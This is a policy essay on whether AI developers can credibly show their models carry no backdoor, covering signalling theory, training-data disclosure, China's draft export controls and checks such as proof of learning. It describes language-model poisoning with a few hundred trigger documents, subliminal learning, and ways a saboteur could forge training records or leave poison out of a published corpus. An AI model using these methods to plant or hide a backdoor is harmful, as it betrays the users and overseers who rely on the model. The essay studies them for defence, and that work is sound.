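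Disclosure must also do the developer almost no harm. Brundage warns that disclosing the information needed to show that an AI project is harmless may compromise security, privacy or intellectual property. An honest developer might keep its training data secret to protect a commercial advantage or avoid a copyright dispute. As long as many honest developers have such reasons, silence is only weak evidence against a developer.

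Finally, buyers must know that the seller is informed, but an AI developer may not know whether its own model has a backdoor. An employee could have planted one without the company's knowledge, or an outsider could have slipped poisoned text into the training data. An honest company might then say nothing about backdoors because it doesn't know.

Publishing only part of the training data does little to rule out a backdoor. If a developer publishes 95% of it, a suspicious buyer should ask what the other 5% contains, since a saboteur would put the harmful examples there. The published part may still be useful for other purposes.

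Eagerness to disclose can also backfire. Harbaugh and To (2005) show that when even fairly mediocre senders can have good news, the worst of those who have it are the most eager to report it. Those with better reputations may keep quiet to avoid looking desperate. The economists tested this by looking at when academics call themselves "Dr" or "Professor" in voicemail greetings and on course syllabi. A respected AI lab might likewise hesitate to advertise a certificate that almost anyone could get. Harbaugh and To suggest that third-party or compulsory disclosure can help, since neither reflects the sender's eagerness.

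### Four kinds of costly signal

Political scientists have a more detailed account of costs, because governments often need to convince rivals that they mean what they say. In 1997 James Fearon distinguished between sinking costs, which a government incurs whatever it does next, and tying hands, which has a cost only if the government breaks its word. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that these differ both in when the sender incurs the cost and in whether its later conduct affects the cost. Combining the two distinctions gives four kinds of signal. A 2023 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied all four to AI and is the source of the examples in the table.

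| Kind of signal | When the sender pays | Effect of later conduct | Example from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | Now | None | Building large facilities to test AI systems |
| Instalment costs | Later | None | Verifying AI systems on a continuing basis |
| Tying hands | Later | The sender pays only if it breaks its word | Publicly committing to test models |
| Reducible costs | Now | The sender can recover the cost by keeping its word | Investing in more interpretable models |

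Sunk costs and instalment costs both correspond to c in the model above. Neither separates a saboteur from an honest developer, because a saboteur has to pay them too and gains more from being trusted. Patell and Guest reach the same conclusion about both when they consider an aggressive state. CSET's examples may still be worthwhile, because a testing facility can find backdoors and continued verification gives buyers a new chance to catch a saboteur with every version of a model. Their value then comes from p, and the developer would gain nothing by paying twice as much for the same tests.

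A developer ties its hands by making a promise that would damage it if broken. An honest developer that promises to submit every model for testing expects to keep the promise, so it expects to lose nothing by making it. A saboteur risks its reputation, but only if somebody discovers the breach and enough customers care.

Reducible costs also work through L, because they resemble a deposit. Suppose a developer hands over a sum D and gets it back unless its model fails a check. An honest developer expects to lose qD and a saboteur pD, so a large deposit separates them if p is much higher than q. Patell and Guest suggest a version for states, in which the United States would place assets in escrow and forfeit them if it broke a commitment to restraint. CSET's example of interpretable models is less like a deposit. A developer that understands how its model works may recover some of the expense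 because the model is easier to repair. For a saboteur, interpretability would mainly make the backdoor easier to find.

Quek also tested how people react to the four kinds by asking 1,707 American adults in December 2017 about a fictional country that threatened war over territory. Each participant read about one kind of signal, with a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale, and rated how likely the country was to carry out its threat. All four kinds made the threat more credible when the cost was high. Only reducible costs, which the country got back by carrying out the threat, also helped when the cost was low.

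Participants in the experiment found a threat more credible when its sender had incurred a high sunk cost. The experiment did not test reassurances or measure whether participants' beliefs were accurate. But if buyers of AI models respond the same way to a developer's expensive safety laboratory, a saboteur with enough money can exploit them by building one.

### Why reassurance is harder than threatening

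A signal needs to carry a penalty only for dishonest senders. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, argues that such signals are common when a government wants to look tough but rare when it wants to look harmless. A leader who really will fight expects to lose nothing by publicly promising to, because only a bluffer would have to back down and face angry voters. But a government that wants to show it won't attack usually has to give something up, even if its intentions are peaceful. Cutting its army, for example, makes it more vulnerable to other countries.

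Because of this sacrifice, honest governments tend to send weaker signals, which hostile governments can copy more easily. Yoder describes signals that other scholars have proposed, so the finding does not rule out a credible reassurance that requires little sacrifice.

An AI developer that published its complete training pipeline would reassure buyers more than one that published a short summary, but it would also help its competitors. An honest developer may therefore publish only a summary, and a saboteur can publish one too. A way to check the training without revealing trade secrets would remove much of this difficulty. Brundage points to chemical factory inspections, which look for weapons production while protecting companies' intellectual property.

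Breaking a promise of reassurance also tends to bring a weaker penalty than backing down from a threat. Yoder cites experiments in which the public punished leaders less for breaking an assurance to a rival, or did not punish them at all. A Chinese developer that broke a promise to American buyers might similarly lose little support at home. Its foreign customers could punish it, but only if they had another supplier to switch to.

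Yoder is also concerned that a hostile sender may wait before acting. In the early 2000s, American observers struggled to interpret China's cooperative behaviour, because even a hostile China would have had reason to cooperate while it grew stronger. A saboteur could similarly release several clean models, win customers in critical sectors, and plant a backdoor only in a later version. A good record is therefore weaker evidence against a saboteur who is willing to wait than against one who wants to act soon.

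### The honest developer that its state can compel

The model so far leaves out the developer that is honest until its government orders it to plant a backdoor.

Patell and Guest describe a related difficulty they call the type shift problem. Standard theories of signalling assume that a sender's hidden characteristics stay the same. If those characteristics can change, a signal that accurately reveals a government's intentions today may be a poor guide to what its successor will do. Brundage similarly notes that outsiders may doubt whether a true claim about an AI developer will stay true. He wants them to have high confidence that, if a developer's plans became harmful, they would see signs early enough to respond. A secret government order to the developer would not produce such signs.

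The American order to Anthropic and China's proposed export ban show that governments are willing to intervene. But these were public measures about who could use a model and what it could do, so they are only weak evidence that a government would order sabotage.

The earlier model can show how much protection a penalty provides. Suppose a developer has passed its checks and won buyers' trust, and its government then threatens it with a punishment K unless it sabotages its next model. The developer gains nothing from the sabotage itself. If it complies, it faces a probability p of being exposed and losing both B and L. It will comply if

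K > p(B + L).

With p at 32%, B at 100 and L at 1,000, a government can coerce the developer by threatening a punishment above 352. If the check exposed 95% of saboteurs, the threat would have to exceed 1,045. Better detection and larger penalties raise the threat needed, but a government that can imprison executives or close a company can probably make a bigger threat than any customer can.

Signals about a developer's intentions may show that it would want to refuse a government order to sabotage its customers, but they do not show that it could. An honest developer may make sincere promises, spend heavily on safety and never harm a customer, then obey such an order next year because it has no choice. Buyers therefore cannot take these signals as evidence that it would refuse.

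A check of the model itself is more informative because it does not depend on why somebody planted a backdoor. A test that exposes 95% of backdoors should work about as well whether the developer acted freely or under orders, provided the state does not supply better ways to hide them. Open weights help because a buyer can confirm that it is running the same file that passed the test. A customer of a hosted service cannot confirm this, since the company could switch models after the check.

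However, the result applies only to that file. A buyer who wants the next version needs a new check, even if the developer's staff and policies have not changed. The alternative is to arrange the work so that the developer cannot carry out a secret order. Patell and Guest call such measures foreclosure guarantees and consider them potentially promising but speculative, because outsiders would find it very hard to verify that the forbidden action had become impossible.

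## Publishing the training data, the code and the data pipeline

A developer that wants to show it planted nothing in its model can publish its training materials. Outsiders are more likely to find a backdoor if they can read the training data than if they have only the weights, so a saboteur ought to be more reluctant to publish the data. That reluctance depends on how much the developer has to reveal and whether anyone can tell that the published materials are the real ones.

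Developers can make their training public in steps. In the table, the data pipeline is the code that collects, filters and mixes the training text, and the corpus is the resulting text.

| What the developer publishes | What an outsider can check | What the developer gives up |
|---|---|---|
| A technical report | Whether the account makes sense for a model of this size and ability | Some design ideas |
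| A description of sources and filters | Whether the model's knowledge roughly fits the description | A list that copyright lawyers can use |
| The pipeline code | What the filters keep and discard when run on a sample of text | Methods that rivals can copy |
| The full corpus | Every document, including any copied from books or from a rival's model | The exact mix of data, and any defence that relies on secrecy |
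| Checkpoints and logs | How the model changed during training, and whether continued training goes the same way | Nearly the whole recipe |

A saboteur can take the first two steps, writing a report and describing the data sources, as easily as an honest developer can. It only has to leave out the details that would reveal the sabotage.

### How far the leading developers go

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, published more than most when it released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Cheung and Wang (2026) report in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July 2026 and uploaded the full weights on 27 July, a day ahead of schedule. Moonshot released a technical report and the "key infrastructure" behind the training alongside the weights, according to Xinhua (2026), the Chinese state news agency. Training infrastructure is mostly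 software that keeps thousands of chips working together. Engineers can learn a lot from it, but it would train a sabotaged model just as well as a clean one. Xinhua does not mention a release of the training data, which developers of open-weight models normally withhold.

Some Chinese developers already see openness as an answer to distrust. Cheung and Wang cite an interview with Li Zixuan, a product director at Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), who said that a Chinese company has to be open to enter the American market because "people just don't accept your API". An API is the connection through which customers use a model on the developer's servers. Open weights address the worry about sending data to China, which may be what Li's customers had in mind, but they do much less to address the worry about backdoors.

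DeepSeek explained its training in more detail in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, published in *Nature* in September 2025. Guo, Yang and colleagues put the computing cost of turning DeepSeek's base model into R1 at $294,000, on top of roughly $6 million for the base model. They also described the base model's pretraining data as web pages and e-books. Some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have learned from them indirectly, but DeepSeek denied adding them on purpose. Peer reviewers could ask for such explanations but could not verify them, since DeepSeek did not publish the corpus.

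Publishing training data is a sensitive subject for Chinese developers. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, reports that the White House accused Moonshot of training K3 on an Anthropic model's answers and of using banned Nvidia chips. If the first accusation is true, Moonshot has a strong reason, unrelated to sabotage, to hide its training data. If it is false, Moonshot could refute it by publishing the data, but would also reveal its data mix to competitors such as Alibaba and DeepSeek.

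Moonshot has since made the more specific claim that it removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data and practice environments of K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3. Mint's *Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro with better coding skills* (2026) reports that the released model scored 81% on Moonshot's own hacking benchmark, while a similar version without the precautions scored 90.5%. Outsiders can test how well K3.1 Pro hacks, but a weak result would show only that the model hacks badly, not what else Moonshot removed or added.

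American developers are no more open with their data. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the training data for their leading models, and OpenAI released only the weights, not the training data, for GPT-OSS in 2025. The main exception among the large companies is Nvidia, which has published trillions of tokens of its Nemotron training data. Nvidia can do this without undermining its business because it sells the chips that others would use for training. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, makes a similar point about Nvidia's commercial interest in open models generally.

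A buyer who demands Moonshot's training data is asking for more than OpenAI offers. This could be reasonable if the buyer thinks the Chinese state is more likely than the American one to give a developer orders, but the buyer is still setting different requirements for two nationalities, as in Spence's model.

### The price of a list

Publishing even a list of data sources can expose a developer to lawsuits. In February 2023, Meta's paper on its first LLaMA model listed the training datasets, including Books3, a collection of pirated books. That July, the comedian Sarah Silverman and two other authors sued Meta for copyright infringement and cited the paper. The Llama 2 paper, released the same month, described the data only as a new mix from publicly available sources.

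In 2025 a judge ruled that Meta's training on the plaintiffs' books was fair use, based on the evidence they had presented. The same year, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. A developer that used only licensed or public text would face less legal risk from publishing a list of its training data, so willingness to publish one may be a better indicator of a developer's copyright practices than of its loyalty to customers.

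*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues, measures how much companies disclose. It awards up to 100 points for information about matters such as training data, computing power and the use of the finished model. In the December 2025 edition, DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26, the only two Chinese firms among the 13 assessed. The American scores ranged from 95 for IBM to 14 for xAI and Midjourney:

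| Company | Country | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | United States | 95 |
| Writer | United States | 72 |
| Anthropic | United States | 46 |
| Google | United States | 41 |
| Amazon | United States | 39 |
| OpenAI | United States | 35 |
| DeepSeek | China | 32 |
| Meta | United States | 31 |
| Alibaba | China | 26 |
| Midjourney | United States | 14 |
| xAI | United States | 14 |

DeepSeek scored close to OpenAI and Meta, so the scores give little support to the idea that Chinese developers are unusually secretive. The average over all 13 companies was about 41, down from 58 the year before, though the questions and the set of companies had both changed. IBM stood out because it gave enough detail for outsiders to rebuild its training data and let auditors see the data itself. The index gives companies credit for disclosing information but cannot establish that the information is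 true.

### Europe's compulsory summary

The European Union's AI Act requires any company that places a general-purpose model on the European market to publish a summary of the model's training content. This applies to foreign developers and to open-weight models, though the Act exempts many open-weight models from other paperwork. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models placed on the market before 2 August 2025.

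In July 2025, the European Commission published a template for describing training data. A developer names the large public datasets it used and describes in general terms any data it licensed, collected from users or generated with AI. For text scraped from the web, it lists the top 10% of internet domains by the amount of content taken, or fewer if it is a small company. It gives the size of the corpus only as a broad range, and the highest range for text is anything above 10 trillion tokens. If it used another company's model to generate training data, it may have to name that model.

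The last item could embarrass a developer that copied a rival. Otherwise the summary is of little use to a buyer who fears sabotage. The Commission designed it mainly for copyright holders and others with a legal interest in the data, who want to know whether a developer took a lot from them. A developer planning sabotage needs very little text. It could put a few hundred documents on an obscure website, well outside the top 10%, and still fill in the template truthfully.

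The Swiss developers of Apertus, who are outside the EU, published a summary with their model. It is hard to say how many other foreign developers have complied, because developers post these summaries alongside their models and on their own websites.

### Developers that publish everything

A few developers have taken all or nearly all of the steps in the table. The best documented is the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle. In November 2025 it released OLMo 3 in sizes of 7 and 32 billion parameters, together with the training data for each stage, the code, the logs and intermediate checkpoints. Ai2 pretrained the larger model on about 5.5 trillion tokens and put the computing cost at about $2.75 million, assuming $2 an hour for each chip. Its OlmoTrace tool finds passages in the training data that match the model's answers word for word, so a user who gets a strange answer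 can look for its source.

Two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, developed Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and released it in September 2025. They trained the larger version, which has 70 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages. They left out text from websites whose owners had asked AI crawlers to stay away, even if it was collected before the owners asked. They published checkpoints and the code for reconstructing the training data.

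There are fully open Chinese models too:

- MAP-Neo (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) is a 7-billion-parameter model for Chinese and English, trained on 4.5 trillion tokens. Its developers, an international research community called M-A-P and several partners including the Chinese company 01.AI, published the corpus, the cleaning pipeline and the checkpoints.
- OpenCoder (2024), by M-A-P and the Chinese company INF, writes software. Its larger version has 8 billion parameters and saw 2.5 trillion tokens.
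- YuLan-Mini (2024), from Renmin University in Beijing, has 2.4 billion parameters and saw just over a trillion tokens. The university published details of the data for each phase of training.

All of these are small compared with the models that distrustful buyers worry about. As a standard rule of thumb, a pretraining run takes six FLOP per parameter per token. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology, cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the largest Chinese models took roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

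| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Approximate FLOP | Largest Chinese models used about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6 × 10^24 | 3 times as much |
| OLMo 3 32B | 32 billion | 5.5 trillion | 1 × 10^24 | 20 times as much |
| MAP-Neo | 7 billion | 4.5 trillion | 2 × 10^23 | 100 times as much |
| OpenCoder 8B | 8 billion | 2.5 trillion | 1 × 10^23 | 170 times as much |
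| YuLan-Mini | 2.4 billion | 1.1 trillion | 2 × 10^22 | 1,300 times as much |

The gap to the largest American models is even wider. Epoch AI estimated that training xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, several hundred times as much as OLMo 3.

Apertus shows that size alone doesn't prevent full disclosure, since it is within a factor of three of the largest Chinese models. The bigger obstacle is probably commercial. Universities, non-profit institutes and public bodies made most of these models and, unlike Moonshot, do not depend on selling access to them. No frontier developer has published its whole corpus, so buyers cannot yet use this signal to choose among the models they most want. A hospital that could make do with a weaker model might reasonably choose Apertus for its openness.

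### Leaving the poison out

Suppose Moonshot published a complete training corpus for its next model. A saboteur in the same position would train on the corpus plus a few hundred harmful documents, then publish the corpus without them, which would take almost no extra effort. In the earlier model of separation, a signal has to expose 32% of saboteurs to deter them, and a corpus that nobody can tie to the weights might expose hardly any.

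Users would catch some crude lies about the training data. If a developer claimed that its model had not been trained on any Japanese, users would notice when it wrote good Japanese. But the harmful documents might be one part in ten million of the training data, and the model's ordinary behaviour would not reveal that the developer had left them out of the published version.

An outsider could retrain the model on the published corpus and compare the two models. At Ai2's cost per operation, one run on the scale of the largest Chinese models would cost roughly $50 million. The new weights would not match exactly unless the outsider also reproduced the order of the data, the random numbers and the behaviour of the chips. If the two models gave different answers in some rare situation, the cause could be an accident of training or a backdoor.

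Publishing checkpoints makes it harder to pass off a false corpus, because each checkpoint has to follow from the previous one by training on the stated data. Without a method for proving that connection, a published corpus is little more than a claim about what the developer used that outsiders can't verify.

A developer that publishes only its pretraining corpus leaves a bigger gap, because buyers can't inspect the data used in later training. After pretraining, developers train a model on much smaller sets of examples to make it follow instructions and solve problems. The backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* came from this kind of training. A saboteur could publish its real pretraining corpus, with trillions of tokens of web pages, and withhold the few thousand examples that planted a backdoor. Ai2 also published the later data for OLMo 3, and a buyer should expect the same from any developer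 that offers its corpus as evidence of honesty.

Nor does even a complete and truthful corpus reveal a backdoor that the developer planted through the weights or the randomness of training.

### Publishing the poison

A saboteur might also publish the harmful documents along with everything else and rely on nobody finding them. In 2025, Anthropic, UK AISI (the British government's AI Security Institute) and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, ran a large experiment to test how many such documents a saboteur needs. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest.

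They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text to make a model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a short trigger phrase. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, continued with the trigger phrase and ended in random words. A hundred documents did not work reliably, but 250 did at every model size, even though they made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training data.

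If an attacker needs the same number of documents however large the corpus is, larger corpora are easier to poison and much harder to inspect. People had often assumed that the attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make larger corpora harder to poison. The same 250 documents, about 420,000 tokens, would make up about one part in 13 million of OLMo 3's training data. Someone reading 300 tokens a minute without a break would need about 35,000 years to read the rest.

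A computer can quickly find random words after a repeated phrase, and a defence contractor could search a published corpus for its own name and read the results. Neither search is possible with only the weights. However, a competent saboteur would use natural-looking documents and a trigger that nobody would think to search for. Producing gibberish is also a simple behaviour, and the study did not establish that 250 documents would be enough to make a model write subtly insecure code, or that the number stays the same for models the size of K3. A more complicated backdoor may need more documents, which would give searchers more to find.

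Even finding poisoned data might not show who planted it. Anyone can put pages on the web, so a developer whose corpus contained 250 poisoned pages could blame a stranger, and it might be right. Buyers would learn that the model was unsafe to use, but not whether to trust the developer's next one.

Searching for suspicious text also fails if the text passes on harm in a form no reader can recognise. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, gave one model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write long lists of numbers. A second model trained on filtered versions of these lists also became fonder of owls, although the lists contained nothing about them. Harmful tendencies spread in a similar way. The effect generally appeared only when both models came from the same base model.

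That condition limits the danger from text that strangers put on the web, since they would have to generate it with a model closely related to the one they wanted to influence. It hardly limits a developer, which has its own base model and often uses one version to write training examples for the next. An outsider who repeated the later training from the published checkpoint, with the published examples, would probably reproduce the hidden trait as well. The match between the two models would show that the developer had used the stated data, but not that the data was harmless.

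Still, a saboteur that publishes its real corpus takes a lasting risk, because it cannot recall the files and somebody may search them years later with better tools. Most saboteurs would be safer leaving the harmful documents out. Publication is therefore a much better signal if buyers can confirm that the published corpus is the one the developer used, because a saboteur would then have to disguise the harmful documents it publishes or sabotage the model without any.

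### China's Announcement 48

An honest Chinese developer may soon need its government's permission to publish some of these materials. The draft export controls that led Tencent and Moonshot to weaken their models' hacking abilities also cover the core technology of the largest models. China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology issued the draft on 16 October as *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理* (2026), usually called Announcement 48. It would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence.

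A large model's core technology would need a licence if the model met any one of these conditions:

- The developer used at least 10^26 FLOP to train it.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks in the global top ten for certain capabilities at the time of export.

ChinaTalk reports that no released Chinese model was thought to have reached the first threshold by 20 October. Four had passed the second: Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8. The third condition is much vaguer, because the draft does not name a ranking body and the ranking could be based on overall performance, a specialised skill, worldwide use or even safety. A developer could stay below 2 trillion parameters by designing a slightly smaller model, but would find it harder to stay out of the top ten on every measure.

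If a model meets one of the conditions, the controlled items include its weights, key checkpoints, underlying source code, architecture and techniques for improving training. These items make up most of what a fully open developer publishes, apart from the training data.

China's data laws recognise "important data", whose misuse could harm national security or the public interest, and a more sensitive category called "core data". Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), an English summary by an American law firm, lists a ban on exporting models that are trained on core data and provided as services. Models provided as services but trained on important data would need an export licence. Akin's list of AI items has no separate entry for a training corpus, but a developer publishing one would still have to comply with China's rules on sending data abroad.

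The Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal explains in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）：同一AI模型，四种出海四种结论* (2026) that exporting such a model may need permission even if the data stays in China. One exception to the important-data rule covers data that anyone can lawfully obtain in public. Another applies if important data makes up no more than 0.1% of the total and the developer meets further conditions, such as preventing the model from reproducing it. To use the second exception, a company has to know its corpus in some detail. An honest company might have to remove documents before publishing the rest, and suspicious buyers would then wonder what it had removed.

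The ministry says it wants to encourage open-source AI, and the draft contains two concessions. The controls do not cover technology that is already in the public domain through an open release or an academic paper. The ministry also promises automatic licences for new open-source releases of restricted technology. Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* relays the ministry's statement that exports could go ahead upon registration. Shivam reports that Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, has said the practical meaning of this promise is unclear.

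The first concession protects what a developer has already published. Anyone may keep using the weights of K3, but Moonshot has not published K3's training data. Any private checkpoints and source code it still has are not in the public domain either. To send a stronger signal about an existing model, a developer would have to rely on the second concession.

One part of the policy took effect at once, on 16 October. Companies must now register before they export any of the listed technologies, including exports they had begun but not completed. The requirement covers transfers of ownership abroad, licences for use abroad, changes to a foreign owner or controller, and anything else the ministry specifies. Companies must state the recipient, destination, intended use and value of the export. These details suit a contract better than a file that anyone can download. ChinaTalk notes that the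 form also has a question about exports made without a contract, which may be meant for open-source releases.

So far registration does not seem to have stopped such releases. ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* cites an account run by China's state broadcaster, which reported that DeepSeek and another developer, MiniMax, had registered by 22 October and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing. The broadcaster has an interest in making the process look easy. In early November, though, Moonshot also put the weights of K3.1 Pro on Hugging Face, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports. The model has about 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, which puts it well above the proposed threshold. It is not publicly known whether Moonshot registered the release.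 All these cases concern weights, and none shows how the ministry would treat a developer that wanted to publish its corpus, pipeline and checkpoints.

The consultation closed on 15 November. Yulchon's *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026), posted on 1 December by a Korean law firm, describes the final scope as still to be decided after the comment period. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), posted two days later, still describes the changes as a proposal. As of early December the ministries had apparently not issued a final catalogue, so the registration duty still applied and the licensing rules had not taken effect.

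The final rules could be stricter than the draft. Cheung and Wang describe a proposal that Chen Bing, a law professor at Nankai University, made in May at a roundtable of China's Supreme People's Court. Developers would register basic open-source technology, undergo security assessments for frontier technology and generally keep the most sensitive technology closed. In *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, the columnist Catherine Thorbecke says she thinks Beijing is not cutting off open models now but is making clear that it can.

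If automatic licences work as promised, Announcement 48 will add little more than paperwork for a developer willing to publish everything to everyone. It could be a bigger obstacle for a more cautious developer that would rather show its code and checkpoints to one foreign inspector, under a confidentiality agreement, to protect its trade secrets. The draft provides automatic licences for open-source releases and a few other cases, such as joint research that uses foreign resources, but not for private inspection. An inspector in another country might therefore have to wait for an ordinary licence, which the ministry could refuse.

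A licensing system also gives the Chinese government a say in which developers may send the signal. If it had ordered a company to plant a backdoor, it would have no reason to refuse that company a licence to publish a carefully cleaned corpus. But it might well refuse an honest company in order to keep valuable methods in China. American buyers, seeing that only the first company had published, might trust it over the honest one.

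## Proving what a training run did without repeating it

A published corpus is good evidence about a model only if the developer trained the model on it. Nobody can properly test this for a frontier model by repeating the training and comparing the results, so researchers have developed cheaper checks, most of which repeat only a small part of the run. Nobody seems to have publicly used any of these checks on a frontier pretraining run.

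### Why nobody repeats the whole run

Money is probably the smallest obstacle to repeating a training run. At Ai2's efficiency, repeating a run the size of the largest Chinese ones (about 2 × 10^25 FLOP) would take about three and a half months on 10,000 chips and cost the roughly $50 million mentioned earlier. A large government could pay that once, but Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) point out in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* that a government repeating the run for every model would need to spend as much on computing as all AI developers combined.

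A repeated run would also produce different weights, because computers round their results, which makes a sum depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a machine keeps three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100 and then another 0.4, it rounds back to 100 each time. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. Training software often tests several ways of doing a calculation and picks whichever is fastest at that moment, so the order can change even on the same machine. Each training step starts from the previous step's weights, so small differences can grow.

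Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, found that switching off this automatic choice removed the differences when they repeated training on the same graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that does most AI training. The differences came back when they used another model of GPU. British inspectors had a similar problem with Huawei's ordinary software, which they could not rebuild to match the version in use.

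An outsider usually lacks the training data as well. For reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that DeepSeek used to make R1, the developer could not hand over the dataset in advance, because the run itself produces the data. The model writes attempts at a problem, a grader scores them, and training makes the better attempts more likely. If a rounding difference changes one word of an attempt, the rest of the attempt may change too, and the repeated run then trains the model on different text.

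### Proof of learning

In 2021 Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed proof of learning, a method that checks a run in short segments so that rounding differences have little time to grow. The developer saves checkpoints at intervals and records the data it used between them. A verifier picks some segments, loads the checkpoint at the start of each, trains on the recorded data, and compares the result with the checkpoint at the end. If the two sets of weights are close enough, the segment passes.

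Proof of learning was meant for disputes over who owns a model. A thief who had copied the weights would need to invent a training history, and the method only had to make this more expensive than training the model honestly. A saboteur is harder to guard against because it has a real training history, wants to conceal only a small part of it, and may be willing to spend more than the training cost.

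Other researchers soon found ways to forge the records. A developer could choose "random" starting weights that were already close to the finished model, or join the beginning of one run to the end of another. In data forging, the most relevant trick here, a saboteur that had trained on a poisoned batch of documents would search many clean batches for one that would have moved the weights in almost the same way. It would then record that batch instead and blame any mismatch on rounding.

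Suliman and colleagues tested whether that excuse works. They trained four small models, with between 1,601 and 5.7 million parameters, and repeated each step ten times to measure the differences caused by rounding alone. Then they ran the published forging attacks. When an attack replaced a whole batch, the mismatch was usually at least 10,000 times larger than the largest rounding difference. With bfloat16, a less precise number format that is common in large training runs, it was still about 100 times larger. A verifier who had measured the rounding differences would easily notice such a forgery.

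Replacing a single example in a batch of 100 worked much better for the forger. With bfloat16, the mismatch was sometimes no larger than the differences that arise in honest training. This is worrying because a saboteur might need to hide only one poisoned document per batch. But the forgeries were closest when the model had already learned the example well, since such an example hardly moves the weights. A document that teaches the model a new backdoor should move them more, at least at first, and so be harder to replace. Suliman and colleagues did not test this.

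The verifier also has to decide how much mismatch to allow. In one of their examples, a verifier measures honest differences of 10^-8 on its own GPU and rejects anything larger. An honest developer that trained on another type of GPU could produce a difference of 10^-6 and fail. An American verifier using Nvidia chips to replay a run done on Huawei chips would have the same problem. A looser limit avoids false accusations but lets a saboteur change more without being caught. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, warn about this in the related setting of training shared among strangers, where a cheat might search for weights that are within the limit but misbehave on chosen inputs.

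### Proof of training data

Choi and colleagues set a stricter goal, which they call proof of training data. The developer must convince a verifier that particular data produced particular weights, and the verifier must be able to detect a false account even if a dishonest developer had plenty of time and computing power to prepare it. They added two tools to the replays.

The first method uses the data to fix the starting weights and the order of training. The developer computes a digital fingerprint of every document and combines the fingerprints with a random number of its choice to make a seed. A public formula turns the seed into the starting weights and a shuffled order for the documents. If the developer later changes one letter of one document, the seed changes and the order becomes completely different. The developer therefore cannot train on one corpus and then find another that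 fits the same checkpoints, except by guessing.

The other tool relies on a model's short-term memory. A model predicts text slightly better just after training on it, and the advantage fades as training continues. Choi and colleagues measure this memory by taking the model's average loss (its prediction error) on text it has never seen and subtracting its loss on the document. If the developer's record is true, this score should usually jump at the first checkpoint after the model trained on the document. A verifier can test a random 1% of the documents this way with about 1.3% of the computation used in the original run, not counting any replays.

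The main experiments used GPT-2, an old OpenAI model design, with 124 million parameters and about 8.8 billion tokens of text. Choi and colleagues also tested published checkpoints from the Pythia models, the largest of which had 1 billion parameters, and found that the memory effect was clearer in larger models. They simulated several ways of cheating:

| What the developer does | What gives it away |
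|---|---|
| Joins two different runs | The weights jump, and the model has no memory of the data before the join |
| Invents checkpoints between two real ones | The model shows no fresh memory of the data it supposedly just saw |
| Claims to have used data it left out | Too many of the claimed documents show no jump in memory |
| Adds data it does not declare | The memory test finds nothing, but replaying the right segment gives different weights |

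A saboteur would add undeclared data, and the verifier cannot test the model's memory of documents it doesn't know about. Replays caught the additions in the experiment, but even the smallest added 5% more text to one segment, or about 25 million tokens. The 250 poisoned documents in the Anthropic and UK AISI experiment came to about 420,000 tokens, less than 0.1% of a segment. Choi and colleagues say that their method cannot yet detect inserted backdoors. It could also miss small direct edits to the weights.

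The seed method also does not work for reinforcement learning, because the developer can't fingerprint data that do not exist yet. The verifier needs access to the data, code and weights, as well as hardware that can replay segments. The developer has to adopt the seed before training starts, so Moonshot could not produce this kind of proof for K3 now unless it had planned for it. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists verifying training data and proof of learning among the field's unsolved problems.

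### Zero-knowledge proofs

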